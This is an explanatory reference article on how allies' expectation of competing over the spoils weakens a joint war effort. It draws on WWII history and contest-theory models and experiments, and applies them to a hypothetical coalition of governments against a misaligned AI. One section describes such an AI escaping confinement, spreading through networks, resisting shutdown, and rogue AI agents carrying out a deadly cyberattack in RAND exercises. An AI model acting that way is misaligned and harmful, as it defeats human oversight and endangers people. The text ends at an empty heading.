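# Post-victory rivalry: how expected competition after the win weakens an alliance against a dangerous AI

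## What is post-victory rivalry, and why does it matter for a fight against AI?

Post-victory rivalry is the competition that allies expect among themselves once they have beaten a common enemy. The best-known case is the alliance of Great Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States against Nazi Germany, from 1941 to 1945. Shared danger brought the three powers together in what a U.S. Naval Institute article (1956) calls a "marriage of expediency", but the National WWII Museum's *The Big Three* notes that they had no common political aims. During the war they quarrelled over the Soviet Union's future borders, the government of the countries they were liberating and the shape of the peace, according to the encyclopedia entry *Grand Alliance*. In January 1941, before the United States had entered the war, two American planners, a colonel and a rear admiral, drafted instructions for American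 delegates to the coming Allied conferences. They warned, "Never absent from British minds are their postwar interests, commercial and military," and advised the delegates to guard American interests in the same way. At Yalta in February 1945, Stalin remarked that unity was not so difficult in wartime and that "the difficult task will come after the war", as quoted in The Daily Signal's *How a Delicate Alliance Defeated Nazi Germany*. The alliance began to unravel soon after Germany's defeat, according to the Library of Congress' *A Memo From Stalin*.

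Post-victory rivalry affects an alliance while the enemy is still standing and each ally is deciding how many soldiers, how much money and how much information to put into the common fight. If an ally expects its partners to become competitors later, that expectation can affect its decisions even if it does not dislike them. This is different from former allies falling out after a victory, as in the Cold War.

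The allies will compete for the spoils, meaning whatever victory leaves to be divided: territory, wealth, technology, or control over the order that follows. Britain and France cooperated on economic policy for most of the First World War. Once victory was certain, they became the main competitors for compensation from Germany, according to a historian quoted in *Brothers in Arms*, an experimental study of alliances by the economists Ke, Konrad and Morath (2013). The right to write the rules of the next international order can be worth more than territory.

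### Other reasons why an ally gives less

Allies hold back for several reasons, and only some of them have anything to do with the peace.

Free-riding is giving less to a common effort because others will do the work. A state free-rides if it leaves its ally's navy to keep the sea lanes open and spends the savings at home. It may be content with its expected share of the spoils, so an agreement on the division would not stop it from free-riding, which distinguishes free-riding from post-victory rivalry. The Max Planck Society's *Once the conflict is over, solidarity in alliances goes out of the window* (2012) reports that in laboratory games run by Ke and her co-authors, pairs of allies who knew they would split the prize peacefully still put in, together, only about half as much effort as their single opponent. Those players expected no fight over the prize, so post-victory rivalry cannot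 explain their shortfall.

A separate peace is one ally's private settlement with the enemy, which leaves its partners to fight on. Soviet Russia made one with Germany and its allies in March 1918, while France and Britain were still at war. The Allies of the Second World War tried to prevent this by insisting on unconditional surrender and forbidding unilateral treaties. According to Macmillan's textbook chapter *The Grand Alliance*, this policy denied Germany and Japan any hope of dividing their foes. Such a pledge keeps every ally in the war but doesn't set how hard each must fight, so an ally can honour it while saving its best divisions for later.

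An ally may also contribute little because it thinks the enemy is less dangerous than its partners do. In *The Coalition* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to the development of AI more capable than any human, describes a future it finds plausible in which either the United States or China is fairly confident that such an AI would kill everyone, while the other government has only enough doubt to hesitate. Better evidence about the danger could bring those two governments together. It would do much less for two governments that already agree about the danger but distrust each other's plans for afterwards.

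These motives are hard to tell apart from outside. Stalin pressed the Western Allies to open a second front in Europe, but in 1942 they invaded North Africa instead. According to the Library of Congress account, they had concluded that a European landing that year would be militarily unsound. Many Russians suspected the Allies of free-riding, content to let Red Army soldiers die in their place. A still more suspicious observer could say that the West wanted the Soviet Union exhausted by the end of the war. All three explanations fit the delay, so a low contribution alone is weak evidence of post-victory rivalry. To show rivalry, one also needs evidence that the contribution would have been higher had the allies not expected to compete.

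### What defeat costs, and why a promise may not help

Victory gives an ally a share of the spoils and spares it whatever the enemy would have done to it. An ally's survival stake is what it loses if the common enemy wins, beyond its share of the spoils. Britain in 1941 depended on its sea lanes to survive, so its survival stake was far larger than any share of German reparations could have been. An ally an ocean away from the fighting may have a much smaller survival stake, in which case the spoils make up more of what it is fighting for.

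Allies could limit the damage from an expected quarrel over the spoils by agreeing on the division beforehand, but a commitment problem often prevents this. A deal that both sides prefer fails because one of them will later be able, and tempted, to break it. Suppose two allies agree to share equally, and the war leaves one exhausted and the other with its army and factories intact. The stronger ally can now demand more than half. The weaker one could foresee this during the war, so it had a reason to avoid exhausting itself. Phillips and Wolford (2021), in *Collective Deterrence in the Shadow of Shifting Power*, use a game-theoretic model of winning coalitions and find that a shift of power among the winners can undermine their commitment to the post-war settlement. This can happen even if both allies meant to keep their promises when they signed.

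### A misaligned AI as the common enemy

A misaligned AI is one that pursues aims its makers and users did not intend and that people cannot reliably correct. The Washington Times (2025) reported that in March 2025 a witness from RAND, an American policy research organisation, asked lawmakers to imagine a similar system, a highly capable one that can write its own programs, breaks out of its confinement, acts on its own across computer networks and, in the extreme case, resists being turned off. A misaligned AI need not be malicious or conscious. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) treats it as a common misconception that only a conscious AI could be a threat, because training can produce complex strategic behaviour whether or not the system has any experience of strategising.

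Unlike Nazi Germany, such an enemy would be something people had built, and quite possibly one of the allies would have built it. According to the same article, states can be expected to demand AI that serves their own interests rather than humanity's, so the most powerful systems are likely to come from states seeking more influence abroad. The allies would then be competing before the danger appeared, and they would be fighting a product of the technology they most want to own afterwards.

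One argument for rivals to fight a dangerous AI together is that, once it has escaped, it can easily cross borders, and a government that clears its own networks has not cleared anyone else's. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four RAND exercises, begun in spring 2025, in which officials and analysts worked through this problem. They played the president's senior security advisers after a cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. In the second half, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were spreading through computer systems worldwide. Players judged that an effective response to a rogue AI would need rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks, but that this would be very hard to combine with the mobilisation against China that some had wanted if Beijing turned out to be the attacker. These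 opinions come from two-hour games in which everyone played an American official, so they are better evidence of how such people reason than of what would work.

The other argument is about prevention. MIRI wants governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans, until there is a safe way to do it. It compares the agreement it proposes to a wartime coalition, but these allies would act before the enemy exists, mainly by restraining themselves and each other. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) reaches a milder conclusion about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which one common definition describes as AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a human. It argues that any strategy for building AGI without unacceptable risk of catastrophe must include international cooperation, and that verification and enforcement would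 make this cooperation more likely to work. It does not estimate how likely governments are to achieve it.

*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) suggests that a fight may be avoidable. It models a misaligned, acquisitive superintelligence that chooses between trading with humans and stealing from them. The superintelligence trades when humans can credibly threaten to punish theft. Even when they can't, competition among several such systems can restrain each one, because people can move away from the greediest. Humanity does worse as these protections are removed, and badly once none are left. On this view, a grand alliance is one of several possible safeguards, and its weakness would matter most if the others had already failed.

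No such alliance exists today, though the two countries most likely to lead one have begun to talk. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of what they now call "super intelligence" and to set up a channel for AI incidents, as Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. In November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the channel would let each country quickly notify the other of serious incidents involving its own models. He added that the two countries' interests would not always coincide, according to the news agency Report (2026), in *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта*. Bessent also said the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control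 of military SI* notes that this agreement appeared in no written statement and that Washington was still restricting China's access to advanced chips. The two countries are thus already cooperating against a danger while competing for the technology behind it, at a stage when neither government is treating the danger as a war.

### The claim and the obvious objection

The central claim about post-victory rivalry is that an ally who expects to fight its partners over the prize values victory less and holds back what it will need for that fight, so the allies together put in less effort than the danger warrants.

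Expected rivalry can weaken an alliance in two ways, which can work separately. First, it lowers the value of victory. If an ally must use a lot of its resources to secure its share, the share is worth less to it now. In the simplest model that Ke and colleagues set out, the expected fight halves what victory is worth to each partner. Second, it gives allies a reason to hold back what they will need after the win. An ally could value victory very highly and still refuse to use up the army, or disclose the secret, that will protect it from its partners. In a fight against an AI, an ally might withhold computing capacity or knowledge of how its own models work.

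Whether an alliance's effort is "smaller than the danger warrants" should be judged against the effort the same allies would make against the same enemy if they had already settled the division and could rely on the settlement. Any shortfall that remained even then would have to come from free-riding or doubt about the danger.

The claim is that post-victory rivalry makes allies contribute less, not that it will split them up during the war. Germany always hoped that suspicion would destroy the alliance against it, but the alliance held. According to the encyclopedia article *The Allies and the Axis*, both sides of the alliance knew even in their worst arguments that they had to stay together until Germany was beaten. An alliance can hold until the end of a war and still fight below its strength. Rivalry doesn't necessarily reduce contributions, though. *External Threat, Internal Rivalry,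 and Alliance Formation*, by Niou and Zeigler, presents a model in which rivals inside an alliance commit more to the fight and free-ride less.

The obvious objection is that nobody holds back in a fight for survival. Ronald Reagan remarked at the United Nations in 1987 on "how quickly our differences worldwide would vanish" if an alien threat appeared, and the forum post *Will international AI alignment cooperation trump the rights of weaker countries?* applies his remark to AI. MIRI writes that a serious enough threat makes old rivalries "a luxury that can no longer be afforded". Its example is Churchill, a lifelong anti-communist who declared on the day Germany invaded the Soviet Union that "the Russian danger is therefore our danger".

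The argument beneath the rhetoric is solid. Expecting a quarrel after the win makes the spoils worth less to each ally, but it doesn't make survival worth less. If an enemy threatens to kill everyone, the spoils are a small part of what each ally is fighting for, so discounting them should hardly change anyone's effort. A misaligned AI of the kind MIRI fears would be the extreme case, since no ally would survive defeat. The objection fails only if something else is true, for instance that an ally fears domination by its partner almost as much as it fears the enemy, or that it doesn't fully believe in the danger. MIRI itself observes that coalition members often turn their attention to the aftermath before the conflict ends, and cites the Bretton Woods conference, which designed the post-war financial system while the war was still going on.

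Whether planning for the aftermath weakens an alliance during the fight is an empirical question. The alliance of 1941 offers one test, because Britain and the Soviet Union argued about the peace while fighting for their existence. No alliance has yet fought a misaligned AI, so evidence for that case has to come from models, exercises and analogy.

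## Why would an ally hold back against an enemy that threatens it too?

An ally that holds back makes its own defeat more likely, so it must expect to gain something by it. Expected rivalry makes victory less valuable and gives the ally a reason to save resources for the contest afterwards. Formal models of alliances show how much each of these motives can matter. The models also suggest that an ally may prefer the enemy to survive, because the enemy keeps a stronger partner in check. These three motives can operate together, but they rest on different assumptions, so a change that removes one may leave the others in place.

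### The hold-up problem

Most of these models describe fighting as a lottery contest, in which each side's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. If one side puts in 30 units of effort and the other 70, the first has a 30% chance of winning. Neither side gets its effort back, whether it wins or loses. Economists often call this a Tullock contest, after Gordon Tullock.

Ke and colleagues illustrate the hold-up problem, in which people invest too little in a joint gain because part of it will later be lost in the fight over its division, with a contest where two allies, A and B, fight a single opponent, C, for a prize worth V. Each player independently chooses how much effort to spend, and each unit of effort costs one unit of money. If the allies' joint effort is a and C's effort is c, the alliance wins with probability a/(a + c). Each ally values victory at v.

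Each player adds effort until one more unit raises its expected winnings by one unit. For an ally, that happens when v·c/(a + c)² = 1. For C, it happens when V·a/(a + c)² = 1. Both expressions equal 1, so v·c = V·a and a/c = v/V. The alliance's chance of winning is therefore v/(v + V). Substituting a/c = v/V into the first equation gives the allies' joint effort, V·v²/(v + V)².

The rest depends on what victory is worth to each ally. Suppose first that A and B will split the prize V peacefully, so victory is worth v = V/2 to each. By the formula, they have a one-in-three chance of winning. With a prize of 450, they spend a total of 50 and C spends 100.

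Now suppose that A and B will fight each other for the whole prize in a second lottery contest. If both spend the same amount s, one more unit of effort raises either ally's expected winnings by V/(4s), so each stops at s = V/4 = 112.5. Each wins half the time, so its expected profit is V/2 − V/4 = V/4. Together they spend half the prize for the same odds as a coin toss. Because they expect this, each values victory over C at V/4 instead of V/2. Their joint effort against C drops from 50 to 18, and their chance of beating it drops to one in five.

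C benefits, as its expected profit rises from 200 to 288 while the allies' combined profit falls from 100 to 27. C also cuts its own effort from 100 to 72. If it had kept its effort at 100, the allies' effort of 18 would have given them only a 15% chance of winning.

Some of the allies' weakness in this example comes from free-riding rather than rivalry. Even when they split the prize peacefully, they put in half as much effort as C, because each ally bears the full burden of its own effort and gets only half of the benefit. Applying the same formula to allies who choose their effort together, as a single player would, separates the two effects. Victory is then worth V to the pair if they will split the prize peacefully, and V/2 if they will fight over it, since the fight destroys the other half.

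| Allies' joint effort and chance of beating C (prize of 450) | Peaceful equal split | Fight over the prize |
|---|---|---|
| Allies choose their effort together | 112.5 (1 in 2) | 50 (1 in 3) |
| Each ally chooses its own effort | 50 (1 in 3) | 18 (1 in 5) |

Free-riding alone and rivalry alone each lower the alliance's chance of winning here from one in two to one in three. The share of the total damage attributed to rivalry therefore depends on whether the allies are already free-riding. Rivalry reduces the effort of a well-coordinated alliance by 62.5 units, but it reduces the effort of an alliance that is already free-riding by only 32. Ke and colleagues' comparison of 50 with 18 is the right one for measuring the effect of rivalry among allies who also free-ride.

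Katz and Tokatlidu (1996), in *Group competition for rents*, analysed groups that first compete with one another for a prize and then, having no agreed rule for dividing it, compete internally. During the first contest the prize is partly a public good, because one member's effort helps everybody in the group. It becomes a private good once the members compete with each other. Münster (2004), in *Simultaneous inter- and intra-group conflicts*, knew of no earlier model with this two-stage structure.

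Esteban and Sákovics (2002), in *Olson vs. Coase*, asked whether anyone would want to join such an alliance. In their model, three players can fight a three-way contest, or two can postpone their own conflict, fight the third together and settle with each other afterwards. Esteban and Sákovics cite the American and Soviet alliance against Nazi Germany as an example. They calculated the outcomes for every distribution of strength among the three players and found none at which both partners preferred the alliance. The outsider always did better when the other two allied.

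If the three players are equally strong, for example, the equations give each an expected profit of about 0.22 of the prize when all three fight separately. If two of them form an alliance, each ally expects 0.15 and the outsider expects 0.41. The allies win 46% of the time, compared with a combined two-in-three chance if they fought separately, mostly because they spend less on the first contest than they would have spent fighting alone.

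Esteban and Sákovics' model is about whether to form an alliance, and it assumes that the alternative is a fight of all against all. It doesn't apply well to a country that the common enemy has already invaded. It does show that the hold-up problem survives a change in the cost of effort, though in a much milder form. In Ke and colleagues' example, every unit of effort costs the same. In Esteban and Sákovics' model, each unit costs more than the last, so allies have less reason to put effort into fighting each other, and their fight destroys a quarter of the prize instead of half. The allies win 46% of the time when they expect to fight each other, but would win 50% of the time if they could split the prize peacefully. Their joint effort falls by about 14%, compared with 64% in Ke and colleagues' example. The effect has the same direction in both models, but its size depends heavily on the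 assumed cost of effort, which is hard to check for a real war.

A more basic question is why the allies would fight each other at all. In *Alliances in the Shadow of Conflict* (Ke, Konrad and Morath, 2013), victorious allies can either split a prize worth V equally or fight over it. Splitting gives each of them V/2 and fighting only V/4, so allies who care only about money always split. The hold-up problem then disappears and only free-riding remains. For rivalry to weaken the alliance, something has to make a fight likely, such as a commitment problem or a proposed division that leaves one ally with too little. An ally as strong as its partner would do better to fight than to accept less than a quarter of the prize.

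The prospect of a fight reduces the allies' effort even when the fight isn't certain. If they think there is an even chance of one, each values victory at three-eighths of V, their joint effort is about 33, and they win 27% of the time. Both figures are between those for no fight and a certain fight. Laboratory tests of this prediction have given mixed results.

The model also leaves out the allies' stake in survival. If C wins, A and B lose only the effort they spent, and adding a penalty for defeat would raise their effort. The free-riding half of the result relies on two further assumptions, that one ally's effort can fully replace the other's and that each ally's share doesn't depend on what it contributed.

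In *Tullock contest alliances with proportional prize-sharing agreements*, Boudreau and Sanders study allies who divide the prize in proportion to their contributions. In the simplest case, each ally faces the same choice it would face if it were fighting alone. With a prize of 450, each spends 100, and the alliance wins two times in three instead of one in three. The allies are no better off, because the extra effort uses up the extra winnings, but the enemy's expected profit falls from 200 to 50. When allies can also lower each other's costs, they do gain from the alliance.

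They see some support in the history of NATO. Until 1966 the alliance relied on nuclear deterrence, which protected every member regardless of who paid for it, and the larger economies spent a larger share of their income on defence. In 1967 NATO adopted a strategy of flexible response, which made each member's own conventional forces more important. Studies of the following decades found that the link between the size of an economy and its defence burden had disappeared, though it returned in the 2000s. This is evidence about free-riding, but it is weak evidence about how allies behave when they expect to compete over the spoils, because NATO's members had none to fight over.

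Konrad's *Strategic aspects of fighting in alliances* surveys other changes to the basic model, including limits on what each ally can spend, information passed between allies, and favouritism towards one's own side. Of these, spending limits matter most for the next reason to hold back.

### Keeping a reserve

In the hold-up models, an ally that puts great effort into fighting the common enemy is no weaker when it later faces its partner, because it can simply add more effort. Real armies can't always replace what they lose. A division destroyed at the front isn't available after the war, so an ally may keep a reserve, meaning resources it holds out of the common fight to use against its partners later.

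Münster's is the closest published model of this choice. Each person divides a fixed amount of time between producing goods, helping their group compete against other groups, and competing against members of their own group. Both contests happen at once, so people don't work out how much effort the internal fight will take before deciding how hard to fight outsiders. The model therefore has no hold-up effect, and people neglect the outside contest only because it takes time away from the internal one.

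In Münster's model, if two groups of two people compete and effort alone decides the contests within and between groups, each person spends half their time competing with their own partner, a quarter competing with the other group and a quarter producing. If half of whatever a group wins is guaranteed to be split equally, each activity takes up a third. Partners then have less to gain from competing with each other, so they spend more time on the outside contest. Münster finds that people also fight less with their own side when more is at stake between the groups, or when effort counts for more in that contest. Psychologists and anthropologists have observed the same tendency in groups facing outside competition.

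In Münster's model, groups share out what everyone produces, so it fits an alliance at war poorly. A simpler example, which is original to this reference and not a published result, covers only the choice between fighting the enemy and preparing to fight the partner. Two allies have one unit of strength each, and the enemy has a strength of 1. Each ally commits an amount x to the common fight and keeps 1 − x in reserve. The allies win with probability X/(X + 1), where X is the total they commit. If they win, they fight each other for the spoils in a lottery contest, where each ally's chance of winning is its share of the total reserves.

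When an ally commits slightly more, the alliance's chance of victory rises at a proportional rate of 1/X − 1/(X + 1) = 1/[X(X + 1)]. When both allies hold equal reserves, that ally's share of the spoils falls at a proportional rate of 1/[2(1 − x)]. In equilibrium the two rates are equal. Since X = 2x, this gives 2x(2x + 1) = 2(1 − x), which simplifies to 2x² + 2x − 1 = 0. The positive solution is x ≈ 0.37.

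Each ally thus commits a little over a third of its strength, and together they win about 42% of the time, compared with 67% if both committed everything. Free-riding does not cause this gap, because strength in the example is useful only for fighting the enemy or the partner. If the allies could rely on an equal split, each would commit all of its strength.

If neither ally held anything back, each would expect to win a third of the spoils, compared with 21% in equilibrium. But if one ally committed everything, its partner could keep a tiny reserve, face no opposition after the victory and take all the spoils. The partner's expected share would almost double, from 33% to nearly 67%. Both allies therefore keep reserves to protect themselves, even though the reserves cancel out and each ally wins the fight over the spoils half the time.

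Changing the assumptions one at a time shows which of them matter.

| Change to the example | Share each ally commits | Chance of victory | Chance if both commit everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 42% | 67% |
| Enemy has a strength of 4 | 45% | 18% | 33% |
| Enemy has a strength of ¼ | 25% | 67% | 89% |
| Allies reliably split half of the spoils and fight over the rest | 50% | 50% | 67% |
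| Half of the committed strength survives and counts in the second fight | 62% | 55% | 67% |

A stronger enemy makes the allies commit more, but neither ever commits more than half, however strong the enemy becomes. This is because the example leaves out the allies' stake in survival. Each ally fights only for the spoils, so even when victory is unlikely, it still cares about its share in the few cases where the alliance wins. The example accounts for how hard the enemy is to beat, but not for how bad its victory would be.

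The result is most sensitive to how many of the committed forces survive. If none survive, each ally commits 37% of its strength. If half survive, each commits 62%. If at least three-quarters survive, each commits everything, because the better odds of victory outweigh the small loss of strength relative to its partner. An ally should therefore be more willing to build arms for the common war, since it will still have them afterwards, than to use them in an offensive with heavy losses.

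This also explains why Niou and Zeigler reach the opposite conclusion, that rivalry makes an alliance fight harder. In their model, countries divide resources between the economy and the military. A country's military fights the common enemy, determines its share of the enemy's wealth, and defends the country if the alliance collapses. The resources it keeps out of the military go to factories and farms, which don't protect it from anyone. A country that fears its partner therefore shifts resources from its economy to its military, which the alliance can also use against the common enemy.

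If all three countries have equal resources, the model gives the alliance a 44% chance of winning when the partners are sure it will hold, and a 56% chance when they think it is equally likely to hold or break up. Each ally prefers a slightly unreliable partner, because the gain from less free-riding outweighs the cost of the additional arms. With equal resources, this is true as long as the probability of collapse is below one half.

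When the allies are unequal, the weaker one carries more of this burden. In one of Niou and Zeigler's examples, the stronger ally spends 35% of its resources on fighting and the weaker one about 45%, because the weaker one has more to fear from a break-up. The stronger ally can contribute less than it would to a secure alliance. An alliance of rivals may therefore have more total strength than a secure one even though one member is holding back.

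Which model fits a war depends on whether effort against the enemy builds up strength that an ally can later use against its partner, or uses that strength up. Most wars involve both. Niou and Zeigler's own account of the Gulf in the 1980s shows states helping a dangerous partner while preparing for trouble with it. Saudi Arabia and its smaller Arab neighbours feared both revolutionary Iran and Saddam Hussein's Iraq. They financed Saddam's war against Iran, but also formed the Gulf Cooperation Council among themselves and moved closer to the United States. In 1990 Saddam invaded Kuwait, one of the states that had supported him.

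### Losing a protector

In both kinds of model so far, every ally wants the enemy beaten. But an ally might not want this if the enemy is what stops its partner from attacking it.

*Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*, by Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, examines how ruling groups form where no institution can enforce a promise. In one example, three players have powers of 3, 4 and 5. Any group with more than half of the total power can remove everyone else, and the survivors can then do the same to each other. The total is 12, so no player can remove the others alone, but any two can remove the third.

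Suppose three players have 3, 4 and 5 units of power, and players 3 and 4 join forces against player 5. Together they have 7 of the 12 units, so they succeed. Player 4 then has more than half of the remaining 7 units and removes player 3. Player 3 expects this, so it refuses to join. The other possible alliances fail for the same reason, because player 5 would remove its partner afterwards, whether that was player 3 or player 4. No alliance forms, and all three players remain.

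Player 5, the strongest, survives even though players 3 and 4 could easily beat it together. Player 3 has nothing to gain from removing player 5, which is its only protection against player 4. Player 4 may offer to spare player 3 after the victory, but it can't bind itself to keep that promise. This commitment problem alone holds player 3 back. Player 3 isn't saving its effort or strengthening its position for a later contest, and it would refuse to join even if victory were very easy.

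The outcome depends more on the balance between the allies than on the strength of the enemy. If the powers were 3, 3 and 5, the two weaker players would have 6 of the 11 units and could remove the strongest. Each would then have exactly half of what was left, so neither could remove the other, and both would join the alliance. A small difference between them, such as 3 and 3.1, would stop the alliance again.

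This sharp change comes from the assumption that the stronger side always wins. If 3 and 4 instead fought a lottery contest with their fixed powers, 3 would still have a 43% chance of surviving, so joining the alliance would risk its destruction but not guarantee it. In practice, a slightly weaker ally can often defend itself well enough that attacking it is not worthwhile, so the example fits best where one ally would clearly dominate the other after the war.

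A larger alliance can be stable when a pair is not. If a fourth player with a power of 10 enters the game, the original three (3, 4 and 5) hold 12 of the 22 units of power, so together they can remove the newcomer. They would also be safe from each other afterwards, because they would be back in the original situation, where no two of them trust each other enough to combine against the third. Joining the newcomer would be fatal for any of them, since 10 is more than the power of any two of them combined. So the three fight the newcomer together.

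The example is a poor fit for a war against a common enemy because doing nothing is safe in it. If two allies together have more than half of the power, their enemy has less than half and can't remove either of them without the other's help, so player 3 can safely leave player 5 alone. Doing nothing isn't safe against an enemy that will attack both allies whatever they do. Player 3 would prefer such an enemy to a victorious partner only if it believed that the enemy could be contained.

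## Do people fight less hard when they expect to fight over the prize?

Ke and colleagues ran two experiments at the University of Munich to test whether people respond to the hold-up problem as their model predicts. Both used the lottery contest from that model. Two students formed an alliance against a third, and all three decided separately how many tokens to spend. A wheel of fortune on the computer screen then picked the winner of a 450-token prize, worth €10, with each side's chance of winning proportional to its spending.

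It is difficult to tell from historical alliances why allies made a weak effort, because states choose their allies and the conflict that brings them together also affects how hard they fight. In their laboratory experiments, Ke and colleagues assigned the alliances and set the rule for the prize. If allies under one rule spend less than allies under another, the difference comes from the rule or from chance.

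### The experiment with two answers

The first experiment, *Brothers in Arms*, circulated as a draft in 2010. In that version, 240 students each played 12 rounds in a single condition. Ke and colleagues reshuffled the groups after every round, so players did not know whether they would meet the same partner again. In one condition, allies who beat the opponent split the prize equally. In another, they had to fight each other for all of it in a second lottery contest.

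In the last six rounds, allies who expected to share the prize each spent 74 tokens, or 16.4% of its value, while allies who expected to fight over it each spent 67 tokens, or 14.9%. The difference was too small to distinguish from chance, and in the first six rounds the allies who expected to fight had spent slightly more. Ke and colleagues concluded that the hold-up problem was apparently not very severe.

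The data were less clear. Given the margin of error, they fit anything from a fall of about 26 tokens per ally to a rise of about 13. The model's predicted fall of 16 tokens, from 25 to 9, is well within that range. But the draft's data do count against a very large proportional effect. The 64% cut that the model predicts would have reduced the allies' spending from 74 tokens to about 27, which is outside the margin of error.

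Players also spent more than the model predicts, about three times as much if they expected to share the prize with their ally and about seven times as much if they expected to fight over it. Overspending is common in contest experiments, and Ke and colleagues suggest several reasons for it that could also hide a hold-up effect. People may enjoy winning for its own sake, or they may want to reach the second contest because they like playing. An ally may also spend heavily against the opponent to look formidable, hoping that its partner will fight less hard later.

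In a questionnaire after the game, about 32% of the allies who expected to share the prize said they had tried to spend less than their partner and benefit from the partner's effort, compared with 48% of those who expected to fight over it. The players who said this did spend less. Expected rivalry seems to have made more players hold back, while others spent enough to keep the average almost unchanged.

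The model predicts that an opponent will make less effort when the allies expect to quarrel, but in the last six rounds the lone players in the draft raised their spending from about 137 tokens to 165. On these averages, the alliance's chance of winning falls from about 52% to 45%, and the opponent's extra effort accounts for more than half of that fall. The evidence for the extra effort is weak, since the increase only just met the loosest of the usual thresholds for statistical significance.

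In their 2013 article, Ke and colleagues report that allies who expect to fight each other over the prize put less joint effort into beating the enemy than allies who will share the prize. They still reported no discouraging effect in a January 2011 working paper, but had reversed the finding by 2012, when they presented the paper at a German economics conference.

Other results also changed between the 2010 draft and the published study. In the draft, allies who would share the prize spent slightly more than their opponent, but in the Max Planck Society's summary of the published study they spent half as much as their opponent. In the draft, former allies fought each other about as hard as strangers did in the same two-person contest, spending roughly 172 tokens each in the last six rounds, compared with 180 for strangers. In the published article, former allies fought harder than strangers.

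Neither the abstract nor the Max Planck summary explains the reversal. A better statistical test of the same data might show that an uncertain fall was significant, but it could hardly change the result from both sides spending about the same to one spending half as much as the other. The published article therefore probably uses new data, a changed design or both. The team's second experiment, run in the same laboratory with the same prize, supports the lower figure for allies' spending. Allies who could split the prize equally spent about 54 tokens each, well below the 74 in the draft.

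The published result deserves more weight than the earlier version because it passed a journal's review and the same researchers have relied on it since. But the finding reversed between drafts, so it needs an independent replication. Studies citing Ke and colleagues extend to 2025 and include experiments on two-stage tournaments, group contests and alliance formation, but none is titled as a replication.

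### When the winners can choose peace

*Brothers in Arms* made winning allies either fight over the prize or share it. In *Alliances in the Shadow of Conflict*, Ke and colleagues let them choose, in a 24-round game with 282 students. After beating the opponent, each ally voted either for a fixed split of the prize or for a fight over all of it. If both voted for the split, they got it, but if only one did, there was a 90% chance of a fight.

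The fixed split was equal in three of the four conditions. In the fourth it was 70/30, and the ally offered the larger share was chosen at random after the victory. In two of the equal-split conditions, allies first had to state whether they intended to share or fight, either privately to the experimenters or publicly to the other players.

| | Equal split | 70/30 split | Equal split, private statement | Equal split, public statement |
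|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allies who voted to fight | 14% | 33% | 17% | 14% |
| Winning alliances that fought | 24% | 54.5% | 27.5% | 25% |
| Tokens each ally spent against the opponent | 54 | 37 | 54 | 53 |
| Contests the alliance won | 48% | 42% | 49% | 46% |

The spending figures are statistical estimates for the last 12 rounds, and the others cover the whole game.

When the split was equal, only about one ally in seven voted to fight. But a single vote was nearly always enough to start a fight, so about one winning alliance in four broke up. Players spent an average of 165 tokens each on the internal contest, much more than the model's prediction of 112.5. When both players spend that much, each wins half the time, so fighting earned each of them about 60 tokens on average, compared with 225 from an equal split.

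Players offered only 30% of the prize could have had 135 tokens without a fight, yet they were about 20 percentage points more likely to vote for one than players offered an equal share. Players offered 70% were about 11 points less likely to do so than those offered an equal share. Ke and colleagues explain this with an evolutionary argument that people care about how they do relative to others as well as about how much they get. A player who thinks this way may prefer a costly fight on equal terms to a peace that leaves the partner with more than twice as much. Spite or a wish to win would have a similar effect.

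Allies facing the unequal split also spent about 17 fewer tokens against the opponent, a fall of almost a third. The hold-up model predicts a similar fall. With the observed rates of fighting, 24% and 54.5%, its formula gives a fall in joint effort of about 24% if allies spend what the model assumes on an internal fight, and about 37% if they spend what the players actually did. Ke and colleagues did not make this calculation themselves, and only the proportional fall matches, since the allies still spent more than twice what the model predicts.

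Risk aversion may also explain part of the fall. An ally did not know in advance which share it would be offered, so the unequal split was a gamble between 135 and 315 tokens. A cautious player could value that gamble at less than a certain 225 and spend less to win it, even without expecting a fight. The conditions with statements of intent help separate the two explanations, because their peaceful split was always equal.

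### Promises and warnings

Before the contest with the opponent, allies made non-binding statements about whether they would share the prize. 81% said they would share when only the experimenters could see the statements, and 89% did when the other players could see them too. But the public promises had little effect on average. Winning allies fought each other about as often as they did without any statements, and allies spent about as much against the opponent.

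Some of the public promises were probably tactical. About 15% of winning allies voted against what they had publicly stated, and more than two-thirds of those had promised to share and then voted to fight. A similar number of the players who made their statements in private also voted against them, but most of these had said they would fight and then voted to share. Nearly everyone promises peace when the promise is public and requires no sacrifice, so it gives a partner little information.

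A public threat had a much larger effect. When a partner announced that they intended to fight over the prize, players spent about 31 fewer tokens against the opponent, a cut of more than half. Because Ke and colleagues matched players at random, an earlier difference between players who heard a threat and those who heard a promise is unlikely to explain this. The result is probably the best evidence in either experiment that expecting a fight lowers effort against a common enemy.

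Some of that cut may still have been free-riding. Players who privately told the experimenters they would fight over the prize spent about 40 tokens more against the opponent than those who said they would share it. Someone who hears a partner announce a fight may therefore think the partner is competitive and will spend heavily anyway, and so spend less themselves. But when the announcements were public, players who announced a fight did not spend significantly more than those who promised to share, so the partner's extra effort was less certain.

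The private statements also show that the players who planned to turn on their partners contributed the most against the enemy. In this game, what they spent on the first contest did not reduce what they could spend on the second, so competitive people could fight hard in both.

After a victory, the chance that a player voted to fight their partner over the prize rose by about 5 percentage points for every 50 tokens by which the player had outspent the partner. Ke and colleagues suggest that people who contributed more felt entitled to more of the prize, wanted to punish a partner who had done little, or were trying to recover what they had already spent. When allies did fight each other, both sides spent more if their earlier contributions had been more unequal.

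Taken together with the effect of a threat, this suggests that fear of a quarrel can help cause one. An ally who expects a fight over the prize puts less effort into fighting the common enemy. The partner then carries more of the burden, which makes it more likely to reject a peaceful split.

The findings on unequal splits, promises and unequal contributions are the same in the journal version (Ke, Konrad and Morath, 2015) as in the earlier version, unlike the findings of *Brothers in Arms*. However, both experiments come from the same researchers and the same laboratory.

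### Alliances that people choose

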